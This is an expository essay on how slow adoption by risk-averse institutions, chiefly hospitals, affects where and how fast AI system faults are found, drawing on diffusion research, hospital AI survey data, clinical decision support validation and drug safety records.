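# How the adoption lag of risk-averse institutions shapes where AI failures first surface

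## What it means to adopt late and for a failure to surface

Adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its use by a given institution. Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies often have long lags, for reasons ranging from money to law. Waiting gives earlier users years to find out what goes wrong, but this justifies the institutions' caution only if those users could find the faults that matter to late buyers.

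In an invented example, a university hospital installs software that warns nurses when a ward patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first year, the warnings go off for half the patients coming back from surgery, whose pulse and temperature are up for ordinary reasons. The hospital's data team works out why, the vendor changes the software, and somebody writes up the episode. Five years later, a hospital with eighty beds buys the corrected version and never has that problem. But its laboratory sends results to the patient record only twice a day, so the software often works from blood values that are many hours old, and its warnings come late. The university hospital could not have found this fault, because its results arrive within the hour. The small hospital has no data team to find it, and its staff would have a hard time telling a late warning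 from a patient who got worse quickly.

### How a technology spreads, and who counts as late

Diffusion is the spread of a new product or practice through a group of people or organisations. Most of the vocabulary used to study it comes from the American communication scholar Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition 1983, first edition 1962) surveyed a field of some 3,000 publications. The total number of adopters, plotted against time, usually forms a stretched S. It climbs slowly, steepens until about half the group has adopted, then flattens as non-adopters become scarce. Rogers explained this shape by arguing that people judge a new thing mainly by what their peers tell them about it, so every adopter becomes another source of advice. He thought the decisive stretch lay between roughly 10 and 25 per cent adoption, after which probably nobody could stop the spread.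 If he was right, a fault discovered later is unlikely to keep the technology from spreading to institutions that do not yet have it.

Rogers divided the curve into five groups by distance from the average date of adoption, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average). The first 2.5 per cent to adopt are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, the next 34 per cent are the early majority, the next 34 per cent are the late majority, and the last 16 per cent are laggards. The groups show only the order of adoption, so laggards may trail by six months or by two decades. Institutions that never adopt fall outside the scheme. For most purposes, it is enough to define an early adopter as one that takes up a technology before most of its peers, and a late adopter as one that does so after most of them.

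Rogers granted that "laggard" is a bad name for the last group to adopt, and added that their resistance may be "entirely rational", since people with little to spare must be fairly sure that a new idea will not fail them. He privately wished he had found a less "inherently negative" word, according to *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals* (2018). The label also reflects an assumption from the early days of diffusion research that everyone should adopt an innovation, and quickly, which Rogers called pro-innovation bias. One of the field's founding studies followed hybrid corn in Iowa, which paid off for every farmer in the sample, so waiting meant losing money. Researchers learned a good deal about who adopted when, and much less about what went wrong afterwards, so diffusion research is a better guide to the length of the adoption lag than to its consequences.

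The categories fit organisations worse than they fit farmers. Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, a systematic review for the UK Department of Health, found "little empirical support" for terms such as "early adopter" and "laggard" as explanations of behaviour. In a hospital or an agency, one person's decision usually depends on someone else's, and the organisation moves back and forth between starting, adapting and using the new thing. This makes even the date of adoption unclear. A hospital may sign the contract one year, switch the system on the next, and have nurses who rely on it only some years later. The date when nurses begin to rely on the system matters most for safety and is the hardest to find in records.

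### Fear of harm and fear of blame

A risk-averse institution gives up expected benefit to avoid a bad outcome. Suppose a system would spare ten patients a year from serious harm for nineteen years, then malfunction in the twentieth and harm forty. Over the twenty years, it would spare a net average of 7.5 patients a year. A hospital that knows this and still declines the system is risk-averse, because it gives up that benefit to avoid the bad year.

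The hospital may fear harming patients or fear being blamed. If it fears harming them, it ought to count every injured patient equally, including those the missing system would have saved. If it fears blame, it leaves those patients out, because people rarely lose their jobs over an alert system the hospital never bought. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study public officials who avoid useful decisions, or make different ones, because they fear personal loss. In health services, Greenhalgh and colleagues found strong evidence that people are less likely to adopt an innovation when its outcome is uncertain and they see the risk as their own.

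Fear of harm and fear of blame can both delay adoption by the same five years. After the purchase, an institution that fears harm has good reason to search for faults in what it has bought, while one that fears blame has some reason not to, since somebody must answer for any fault on record.

### From fault to repair

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as basing warnings on old blood test results. Several people have to act before a failure is repaired, and any of them may not.

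| Step | Who acts | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs | Nobody need do anything | It leaves no trace, as when an alert should have fired and did not |
| Someone notices | Nurse, doctor, patient, data analyst | Staff take the bad result for the course of the illness |
| Someone identifies the system as the cause | Safety or technical staff with access to the logs | They find a tired nurse and stop looking |
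| Someone reports it | The institution's safety or legal office | It fears a lawsuit, or no rule requires a report |
| Others hear of it | Vendor, regulator, journals, user groups | The report sits unread, or the vendor tells only the customer who complained |
| Someone repairs it | Vendor or local technicians | The correction reaches some sites and misses others |

A failure surfaces when people recognise it as the system's fault and word of it spreads beyond the place where it occurred. A failure can be repaired without surfacing. If a hospital's technicians change a setting and tell nobody, their own patients are safer, but the next buyer still receives the old setting.

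Tracing a bad outcome to software is hard because many steps separate them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes the steps from a weakness in data or design to a wrong output, to staff accepting or questioning that output, to a changed test or treatment, and finally to possible harm to a patient. An investigator has to work through these steps in reverse. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reviewers later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these had passed into the final documentation. A subsequent trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after two weeks, so a clinic that tracked only outcomes might well have missed the harmful recommendations.

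The clearest evidence of how many failures go unrecorded or unreported covers hospital harm in general, of which software faults are a small and probably less visible part. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm events that an earlier review had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, and looked for them in the hospitals' own incident and surveillance systems. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that half were missing, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements. According to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to outside bodies, and the hospitals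 reported five. These numbers are small and the events date from October 2018. Hospitals are capturing more harm events over time, though. The trade publication TechTarget compares the 49 per cent they missed with 86 per cent in the inspector general's 2012 report.

For AI products, the outside body in the United States is usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a database of adverse events with medical devices. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) calls it unclear how well the database captures problems specific to AI. Sebin and Sebin point out that reports rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, data transfer, workflow or users, and that nobody knows how many times the devices were used for a given number of reports. A late adopter can learn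 from such a database that a failure is possible, but not how often to expect it.

### Two rival answers

One argument for adopting late is that earlier users have already found the technology's faults and borne the losses. *A model for 'reverse innovation' in health care* (2013), summarising Rogers, puts most failures among the innovators, whose money helps them absorb the losses, though "failure" there includes products that merely disappointed. Faults can surface this way even when reporting is poor, as long as use is heavy. Let a fault occur *n* times among early adopters, and let *p* be the chance that any one occurrence gets noticed, traced, reported and heard of elsewhere. If occurrences are independent, the chance that the fault has surfaced is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose each of those four steps succeeds only half the time, so that *p* is one in sixteen. After fifty occurrences, the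 chance that the fault has surfaced is 96 per cent. The late buyer then gets the corrected version and has peers who can explain it.

The rival answer is that late adopters lack the means to see the faults that remain. The same formula shows why some faults remain. When a fault passes for ordinary illness, *p* may be one in a thousand, and fifty occurrences bring the probability of detection to about 5 per cent. When it arises only under conditions that early adopters do not have, like the twice-daily laboratory batches, *n* stays at zero however long others wait. Early and late adopters do differ in such ways. In the studies that Rogers collected, mostly of individuals and farms, earlier adopters had more wealth, more education and larger operations. The pattern has exceptions. The anthropologist Frank Cancian reanalysed 49 sets of farming data and in 23 of them found people of lower-middle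 standing ahead of those just above them at an early stage. Still, the faults left when a poorer institution buys are the ones that richer institutions' checks missed. To catch them, the newcomer needs detection capacity, meaning the staff, data and procedures to notice a failure and trace it to the system.

The case for waiting would be stronger if late adopters had fewer harms per patient than early adopters did at the same time after installation, and if they could have read beforehand about the faults they did meet. Failure modes at late sites that nobody had described, or a drop in a system's measured performance when it moved to those sites, would count against waiting. A low number of reports from late adopters doesn't show whether waiting helps, because it could mean that there are few faults or that few people are looking. Only a search that does not depend on the institution's own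 reporting, such as an outside review of patient records, can distinguish the two.

### Clinical decision support as a test

Hospitals have been running something like this experiment for decades. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about individual patients. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023) lists everyday examples, such as a reminder that a patient is due a flu shot, a warning that two drugs interact, and an alert that a patient is deteriorating. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2021) puts complex risk prediction at the far end of the range. *The Potential of Clinical Decision Support Systems for Prevention, Diagnosis, and Monitoring* (2020) traces work on computerised decision support back about fifty years, and *An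 overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) dates its first use to the 1980s. Early and late adopters have therefore both had time to build up a record, as they have with computerised ordering of drugs and tests.

Late adopters also benefit because many hospitals run the same product. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records to 41.3 per cent of the US inpatient market, sells prediction tools along with them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies that tested these tools on more than 2.3 million patients, and pools the results for the five tools that had more than one study. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a true case above a non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's index of patient deterioration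 scored 0.79 against the company's own 0.80, so a late buyer who trusted the published figure would have been right about average performance. Its sepsis model scored 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In one of the sepsis studies, the score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The other two sepsis studies both came from the University of Michigan. Small hospitals can read such results for free, but cannot tell from them where in that range their own wards fall. For that they need local validation, which means testing a system on the institution's own data and cases.

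The comparison with today's AI is weakest for generative systems, which write text in reply to whatever a user types. A pharmacist can read the rule behind a drug-interaction alert and try it on a few dozen prescriptions. A language model has no such rule to read, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. The written record of early use is also thin. Sebin and Sebin cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

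An institution that has waited five years may also be relying on experience with a product that no longer exists. Sebin and Sebin cite another analysis, which found that 44.9 per cent of the radiology AI devices the FDA had approved had already received software updates. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer on the same day. Official adoption dates can also miss earlier use by staff. Hospitals could decide when decision support arrived because it was built into the patient record system, but a doctor can consult a chatbot on a phone. Staff at an institution that officially adopts late may therefore have been using AI without approval almost from the start.

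## Why some institutions adopt late

Whether an institution gains from adopting late depends partly on why it was late. A hospital that spent five years reading other hospitals' results has learned something from the delay, but one that waited because it was short of money may not have. Adoption dates alone don't distinguish these cases, and economists and sociologists have proposed several quite different reasons for the same delay.

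### News travels slowly

People may adopt a technique when they meet someone who already uses it, in which case the late adopters are the ones who hear about it last. The American economist Edwin Mansfield built a model on this idea in 1961 and tested it on twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing. On average, it took 5 to 10 years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation, according to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*.

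The model treats an innovation like an infection. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out the steps. Let *P* be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings a user together with a non-user is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). Adoption then grows at the rate

d*P*/d*t* = *nP*(1 − *P*),

where *n* reflects how likely a newly informed firm is to adopt. The product *P*(1 − *P*) is about 0.05 when 5 per cent of firms have adopted, 0.25 at the halfway point, and 0.05 again at 95 per cent. Adoption is therefore about five times as fast in the middle as near either end, which gives the S-shaped curve. But slow news was not the whole of Mansfield's explanation. He let *n* vary with the profit and cost of each innovation, and these accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in speed between the twelve.

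Hospital managers in 2026 have all heard of AI. What may still travel slowly is evidence that a particular tool works. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, separates hearing about an innovation from seeing enough results to be convinced. Applied to a hospital, his learning model begins with a first guess at the tool's benefit, which the hospital revises as it hears how others have fared. On average it adopts when the accumulated use by others reaches

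*r* = *τ*(*c* − *m*) / [*β*(*μ* − *c*)].

Here *c* is what the tool costs the hospital to use, *μ* is the true average benefit, and *m* is the hospital's first guess at that benefit. *τ* is the number of results that would carry as much weight as that guess, and *β* is the rate at which other users' results reach the hospital. Suppose *c* = 4, *μ* = 6, *m* = 2 and *τ* = 10. The hospital then needs to hear of ten results before it adopts. If it hears of only one result in five, other users must produce fifty. If the true benefit is 5 instead of 6, the hospital needs twenty results, and other users must produce a hundred.

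A hospital can adopt late because it is pessimistic or stubborn, which resembles caution, or because it has little to gain or few contacts. Young assumes that everyone can expect the same benefit and that users' results are visible. The first assumption fails for the eighty-bed hospital with twice-daily laboratory results, and the second fails when staff mistake harm for illness.

### The benefit is smaller, or comes later

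Hybrid corn was profitable for every farmer in the Iowa sample, but it was more profitable in some places than in others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted an S-curve to adoption in each American state and farming district, then compared when the curves began, how steeply they rose and where they levelled off. He attributed most of the differences to profit.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) reports that hybrids covered 10 per cent of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. For much of that time Southern farmers had nothing suitable to buy, because breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell most. Alabama's farmers got varieties bred for conditions like theirs, so they could learn only so much from a decade of Iowa harvests. A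 small hospital is in a similar position if a vendor first builds a product for large hospitals and years later adapts it for small ones, because the adapted version is new.

Once good hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers took it up faster where it earned them more. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 per cent more than the old varieties almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that gave 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that gave 20. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid use levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of the corn acreage because the seed was not profitable on the rest. Griliches admitted that he could rarely separate the effect of poor corn land from that of farmers' poverty, since the two so often coincided. The western plains were an exception, because the land suited corn badly but the farmers were not especially poor.

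Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his acreage with hybrid corn at first, and newcomers became bolder only very late in its spread. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, likewise found that firms that started late replaced their old methods faster than early starters had. Switching quickly makes sense if the early users' experience applies to the late adopter, but if it doesn't, the late adopter has cut short the small trial in which it might have found that out.

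An institution's size can delay adoption even when everyone knows what a machine does. David studied the horse-drawn reaper, which saved harvest labour but cost the same whether a farmer had ten acres of wheat or a hundred, so it didn't pay below a certain acreage. Inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but according to the Richmond Fed, farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. David's explanation was that most farms had been too small. As farms grew and wages rose relative to the price of the machine, it paid for more farmers to buy one. David calls people who operate below such a threshold "rational non-adopters". If a monitoring tool saves a hospital $20 per admission but needs an analyst who costs $120,000 a year, it pays only in hospitals with more than 6,000 admissions a year.

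Small users can sometimes get around this. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found that a surprising number of small farmers were among the early buyers of reapers, and that farmers shared the use of the machines through local markets and cooperative arrangements. Small hospitals can similarly share an analyst, for instance by joining a larger group.

A buyer may also wait because the product is getting better or cheaper. In a model that David developed with Olsen, a firm should buy when a year's benefit exceeds a year's interest on the price plus the expected fall in price over that year. If a tool costs $100,000, interest is 5 per cent and the price is expected to fall by $20,000, the tool must bring in more than $25,000 a year to be worth buying now. AI products improve so quickly that a hospital could keep postponing for a long time on these grounds, without considering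 safety. When it does buy, it gets the newest version, whose faults people have had little time to find.

### Letting a neighbour go first

Institutions can also wait so that others take the risk of trying a tool first. Suppose a tool yields +1 a year with probability 0.7 and −3 a year with probability 0.3, over five years, and one year's use by any hospital reveals which. A hospital that goes first expects to lose 0.2 in the first year (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). It then keeps the tool only if the yield is positive, which adds an expected 2.8 over the remaining four years (0.7 × 4), for a total of 2.6. A hospital that lets its neighbour go first skips the trial year and expects 2.8, but if every hospital waits, none gains anything.

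Each hospital would like the other to go first, though going first pays. If both hold out for a year, they face the same choice with four years left, and going first is then worth 1.9. A hospital that cannot predict its neighbour is indifferent between going and waiting when

2.6 = 2.8*q* + 1.9(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the chance that the neighbour goes. This gives *q* = 0.78. If both hospitals go with that probability, there is a 5 per cent chance that neither does. With ten hospitals, each needs only one of the other nine to go, so each goes with a probability of about 15 per cent, and the chance that nobody does rises to 19 per cent. Whether there are two hospitals or ten, about one and a half go first on average.

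Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994) proves a similar result for investors. Beyond a certain number of players, adding more only increases the number who wait. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper explain that delay also cancels everything the players could have gained by watching one another. In the hospital example, each hospital ends up with 2.6 on average, the same as if it could not see its neighbours.

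The investors in Chamley and Gale's model learn less than the hospitals do. They see that someone else has invested, which suggests that the other investor had good private information, but they never see how the investment turned out. As a result, investment in large groups stalls for a long time, then either surges or collapses. If the investors are also patient, hardly any of them make a bad investment, but they may all pass up a good one.

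Competition can shorten the wait. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms deciding when to invest. The first to invest can win a larger share of the market, while the second learns from the first one's experience. The result is either a race or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to invest. A bank that fears losing customers has some reason to race, but a court has no customers to lose, so on this account we would expect courts to wait longer than banks.

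The gain from waiting depends on hearing about the neighbour's bad year. If a bad tool's faults have only a 50% chance of becoming known, the hospital that waited will sometimes buy the bad tool anyway and lose 3 in its own first year. Waiting is then worth 2.35, less than going first.

### Knowing enough to learn from others

Even when information about an AI system is public, an institution needs people who can understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. Mansfield similarly observed that firms that spent more on research were quicker to adopt technology that others had developed, because research gave them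 "a window" on what was happening elsewhere. A hospital that reads that Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside tests than the company had reported needs someone who can judge what that means for its own wards, and whether to change the settings or turn the model off.

In the waiting example, suppose a hospital cannot recognise a bad tool even on its own wards, and so keeps it for the full five years. Going first is now worth −1 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15). If the neighbour's news is reliable and the hospital can understand it, waiting is still worth 2.8, so the hospital gains 3.8 by waiting, compared with 0.2 for a hospital that can judge the tool itself. But the hospitals with the strongest reason to rely on others' findings are also the least equipped to use them. If the inexpert hospital hears and understands the bad news only half the time, the value of waiting drops to 1.0. If it catches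 less than about a fifth of the bad news, it would do better without the tool.

Cohen and Levinthal warned that an organisation that doesn't build expertise early in a fast-moving field may find it hard to build later, because it no longer understands new developments well enough to see which matter. A hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI may then be worse at reading a safety report than it would have been after a few years of cautious use.

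### Doing what respectable institutions do

Institutions also adopt things because their peers have them, and hold back while few do. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how American cities between 1880 and 1935 began to appoint officials by examination instead of political favour. Where the state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere, a city's own circumstances helped predict whether it would adopt early, but became less predictive over time. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that later cities adopted the reform largely because people had come to expect it of a proper city.

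*The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) argues that people adopt an innovation without looking to their peers if it fits an accepted type, and otherwise watch what others do. On this view, a hospital might buy its tenth alert system without paying much attention to neighbouring hospitals, yet put off a chatbot for patients until several of them had one.

Copying can make the number of users a poor guide to quality. One of ten hospitals might adopt a tool on its own judgement, a second once one hospital has it, a third once two have it, and so on. All ten would then have the tool because of a single hospital's opinion. If the second hospital had needed to see two users, only the first would have adopted it. Young calls these required numbers of users social thresholds, and notes that adopters who follow them respond to an innovation's popularity, not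 its performance.

Late adopters may also copy how others use an innovation. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, studied total quality management, a continuous improvement programme from manufacturing, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored it to their needs and became more efficient, while later ones took the standard version and gained legitimacy, meaning that outsiders regarded them as properly run. Software is different from a management programme, but the same habit would be dangerous there. The small hospital in the invented sepsis example might have found out about its laboratory schedule if someone had tried to fit the warnings to how its wards worked.

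### Caution, money or the vendor already installed

American hospitals provide the best figures for telling these motives apart, but even those figures separate them poorly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of non-federal hospitals, 2,080 of which gave usable answers in 2024. Predictive AI here means statistical or machine-learning software that works with the electronic patient record and gives each person a classification or risk score.

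| Hospitals | Using predictive AI, 2023 | Using predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 71% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Non-profit | 75% | 80% |
| For-profit | 60% | 69% |
| Government-owned | 39% | 44% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 46% | 50% |
| Market-leading record supplier | 87% | 90% |
| Any other record supplier | 48% | 50% |

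Money must be part of the reason some hospitals adopt late. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds over which to spread the cost of an analyst, and 96 per cent of the largest hospitals use predictive AI against 59 per cent of the smallest. But the widest gap in the table is between hospitals in systems, at 86 per cent, and independent ones, at 37 per cent. Systems can share staff and costs, as the small farmers did with their reapers. They can also decide for all their hospitals at once, so the 86 per cent may represent far fewer decisions than hospitals. A single decision by one large system can make the national rate jump.

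Wealth alone does not make an organisation adopt AI early. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scored the annual filings of America's largest listed companies and found that 11 per cent had AI deeply integrated into their business in 2025, with another 10 per cent using it in production. Technology companies made up two thirds of the deep adopters. Most of the companies studied could have paid for more AI than they used. These rates are not comparable with those in the hospital survey, which sets a much lower bar by counting the use of one risk score as adoption.

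A hospital's patient record supplier makes almost as much difference to AI adoption as belonging to a hospital system. Nine in ten customers of the market leader, presumably Epic, use predictive AI, compared with half of other hospitals. Among the hospitals that use it, 80 per cent get at least some of it from their record supplier. For many of them, adoption may have meant turning on a feature of software they had already bought. A hospital may therefore adopt late because it chose a different record system years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

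Caution might instead affect what hospitals use the software for. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose from 43 to 45 per cent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the risk of errors may be discouraging hospitals from using it for treatment recommendations. But use also varies with the supplier. Among hospitals with AI from their record supplier, 53 per cent used it to recommend treatments, compared with 16 per cent of those with AI only from other sources. And nine in ten users already had software that predicts the course of inpatients' illnesses, where a mistake can do serious harm.

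In principle, the adoption curve could help distinguish the explanations. Young proves that if an innovation spreads by contact alone, adoption cannot speed up once half the group has it, however much the members differ. He also shows that if people wait for evidence, adoption slows at the very start, before there are many results to see. But *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, notes that an S-curve can arise in many ways. David derives the same curve from a falling break-even size alone, with no shortage of information, and Metcalfe warns that the curve's shape seldom reveals its cause. The hospital survey gives only two points, 66 and 71 per cent, which are too few to show the curve's shape.

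Among hospitals that use the market leader's records system, the one in ten that report no predictive AI are the most likely to be cautious, since price and access probably aren't what stops them. But some of these may have tried a tool and dropped it, or seen no use for one. The other late adopters are mostly small, independent or tied to another supplier. Their delay probably has more to do with circumstances than with caution, and there is little reason to assume that they used it to study other hospitals' mistakes.

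## How use and checking together bring failures to light

Early users are more likely to find a fault the more they use a system and the better they check its results. The model below illustrates how use and checking combine. Its numbers are invented, and the model does not come from the literature.

### Ten early hospitals and a hundred late ones

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in a particular way each time someone uses it. (In the earlier formula for surfacing, *p* was the chance that news of one occurrence gets out.) Hospital *i* makes *n*ᵢ uses a year and recognises a share *c*ᵢ of the failures that occur there, so each use has a chance *p* × *c*ᵢ of producing a recognised failure. If uses are independent and failures are rare, the chance that the hospital recognises none all year is very close to exp(−*p* × *n*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ), where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised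 to the power *x*. Multiplying these chances across hospitals adds the exponents. The chance that at least one hospital recognises the failure is therefore

1 − exp(−*p* × Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ),

where Σ is the sum over all hospitals. A hospital with 5,000 uses that recognises 10 per cent of failures counts for as much as one with 500 uses that recognises every failure.

In a hypothetical example, a failure occurs once in 2,000 uses. Ten early hospitals each use the system 5,000 times a year and recognise 10 per cent of failures. A hundred late hospitals each use it as often but recognise only 0.1 per cent.

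| | Ten early hospitals | Hundred late hospitals | All 110 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 50,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 |
| Average failures a year | 25 | 250 | 275 |
| Average recognised failures a year | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Chance of recognising at least one in a year | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Average failures up to the first recognised one | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The late hospitals have ten times as many failures as the early ones but a much smaller chance of finding the fault. The bottom row depends only on how well hospitals recognise failures. Staff who recognise one failure in ten need ten failures on average to recognise one, and heavier use only shortens the time this takes. The early group needs about five months on average to find the fault, and the late group on its own would need four years.

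If the late hospitals wait until the early ones have found the fault and the vendor has corrected it, about ten failures occur. If all 110 hospitals start together, somebody recognises the fault about two weeks sooner, but after about a hundred failures. Even one late hospital that was as good at recognising failures as the early ones would contribute as much to finding the fault as the other 99 combined, and would raise the late hospitals' chance of finding it within a year from 22 to 39 per cent.

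If the failure occurs only among the late group's patients, like the delayed sepsis warnings at the hospital with twice-daily blood results, early use adds nothing to the sum. The late hospitals then begin their search on the day they adopt, with a 22 per cent chance of finding the fault in the first year and a 71 per cent chance within five years. Even when the fault also occurs at early hospitals, it can be too rare there for early use to help much. If it occurs once in 200,000 uses among their patients, five years of early use give only a 12 per cent chance of finding it.

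### What a clean record proves

A buyer often sees only that other hospitals have used a system many times without a particular failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple way to interpret such a record, the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the same arithmetic as the model. If the event has probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is about exp(−*p* × *n*), which is 5 per cent when *p* × *n* is 3 and lower when *p* is higher.

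A hospital that has used a system 5,000 times without a failure can therefore put the rate below about 1 in 1,700, which does not rule out the 1-in-2,000 failure. This limit assumes that staff would have recognised every failure. If they recognise only a share *c*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *c*), which is 1 in 167 for one of the early hospitals in the example and 3 in 5 for one of the late hospitals. The late hospital's clean record is almost no evidence by itself, although staff would notice a system that failed in every second use, because people recognise frequent failures more easily.

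The rule also explains why trials before approval miss rare harms. Most trials supporting FDA drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, that reaction could still affect 1 patient in 333. A harm that affects 1 in 2,000 has only a 39 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 patients.

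### What the model leaves out

The model does not cover reporting. If the early hospitals report only one recognised failure in ten, the chance that outsiders hear of the fault within the year is 22 per cent, although the chance that at least one early hospital knows about it is still 92 per cent.

Failures may also share a cause and so not be independent. After years without errors, a bad update can produce dozens of wrong outputs in an afternoon. Suppose the early group's failures come in batches of 25, each at a single hospital, with one batch a year on average. Staff have a 93 per cent chance of recognising at least one failure in a batch. But in 37 per cent of years there is no batch, so the chance of finding the fault within a year drops from 92 to 60 per cent.

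Hospitals can also miss the same faults. Suppose all ten early hospitals rely on the same monitoring tool, which detects 20 per cent of failures from half the kinds of fault and none from the other half. The hospitals still recognise 10 per cent of failures on average, but their chance of finding any given fault falls to about 50 per cent. Adding more hospitals with the same tool would hardly raise that chance.

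Finally, the model assumes that somebody can recognise a failure from a single case. But some faults only make a common event a little more common. If a faulty system raises deaths on a ward from 150 to 160 per 1,000 patients, none of the 160 deaths looks different from the others. Somebody has to compare death rates with and without the system. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 20,000 patients in each group.

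### How long discovery takes with drugs

Prescription drugs have a long record of harms discovered through use. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, up to February 2017. They found 123 safety events, which affected 71 of the medicines (32 per cent). Three were safety withdrawals, and the rest were new boxed warnings (prominent label warnings of serious risks) or FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of first events came between 2.5 and 6 years after approval.

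The FDA can grant accelerated approval on early evidence, and medicines approved this way had 2.2 times the rate of safety events in the same study. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. Most of these actions added ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two delays are not directly comparable.

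In 1999 the American advocacy group Public Citizen advised people to wait five years after a new drug's approval before taking it, unless the drug was a real breakthrough. According to *The seven year rule for safer prescribing*, the group based the five years on an impression and lengthened the wait to seven after a study of what happened to drugs approved from 1975 to 1999.

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) examined 26 annual volumes of a standard reference book of drug labels. Of 548 new drugs, 56 acquired a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. After allowing for drugs that had not been on sale for long, the study estimated a 20 per cent chance of either outcome over 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals within two.

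Waiting seven years is therefore a good way to avoid drugs that will be withdrawn, since 94 per cent of the 16 withdrawals came within that time. It is a much worse way to learn about serious risks in the drugs that stay on the market, because half of all the changes came later. As with waiting for a neighbouring hospital to go first, it also works only if others use the drugs in the meantime.

According to Lasser and colleagues, less than 10 per cent of adverse reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system, because some go unnoticed and others are noticed but not reported. Warnings were also slow to spread between similar drugs. Timolol, metoprolol and atenolol are all beta-blockers, and patients with heart disease can get worse if they stop taking them abruptly. Timolol received a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987. Three other beta-blockers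 had no such warning when the study ended.

Early use can also include patients for whom a drug was not approved. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time acid reflux in adults, but many paediatricians prescribed it to infants, and 24 infants reportedly died. Those paediatricians could have learned little about the risk to infants from trials in adults.

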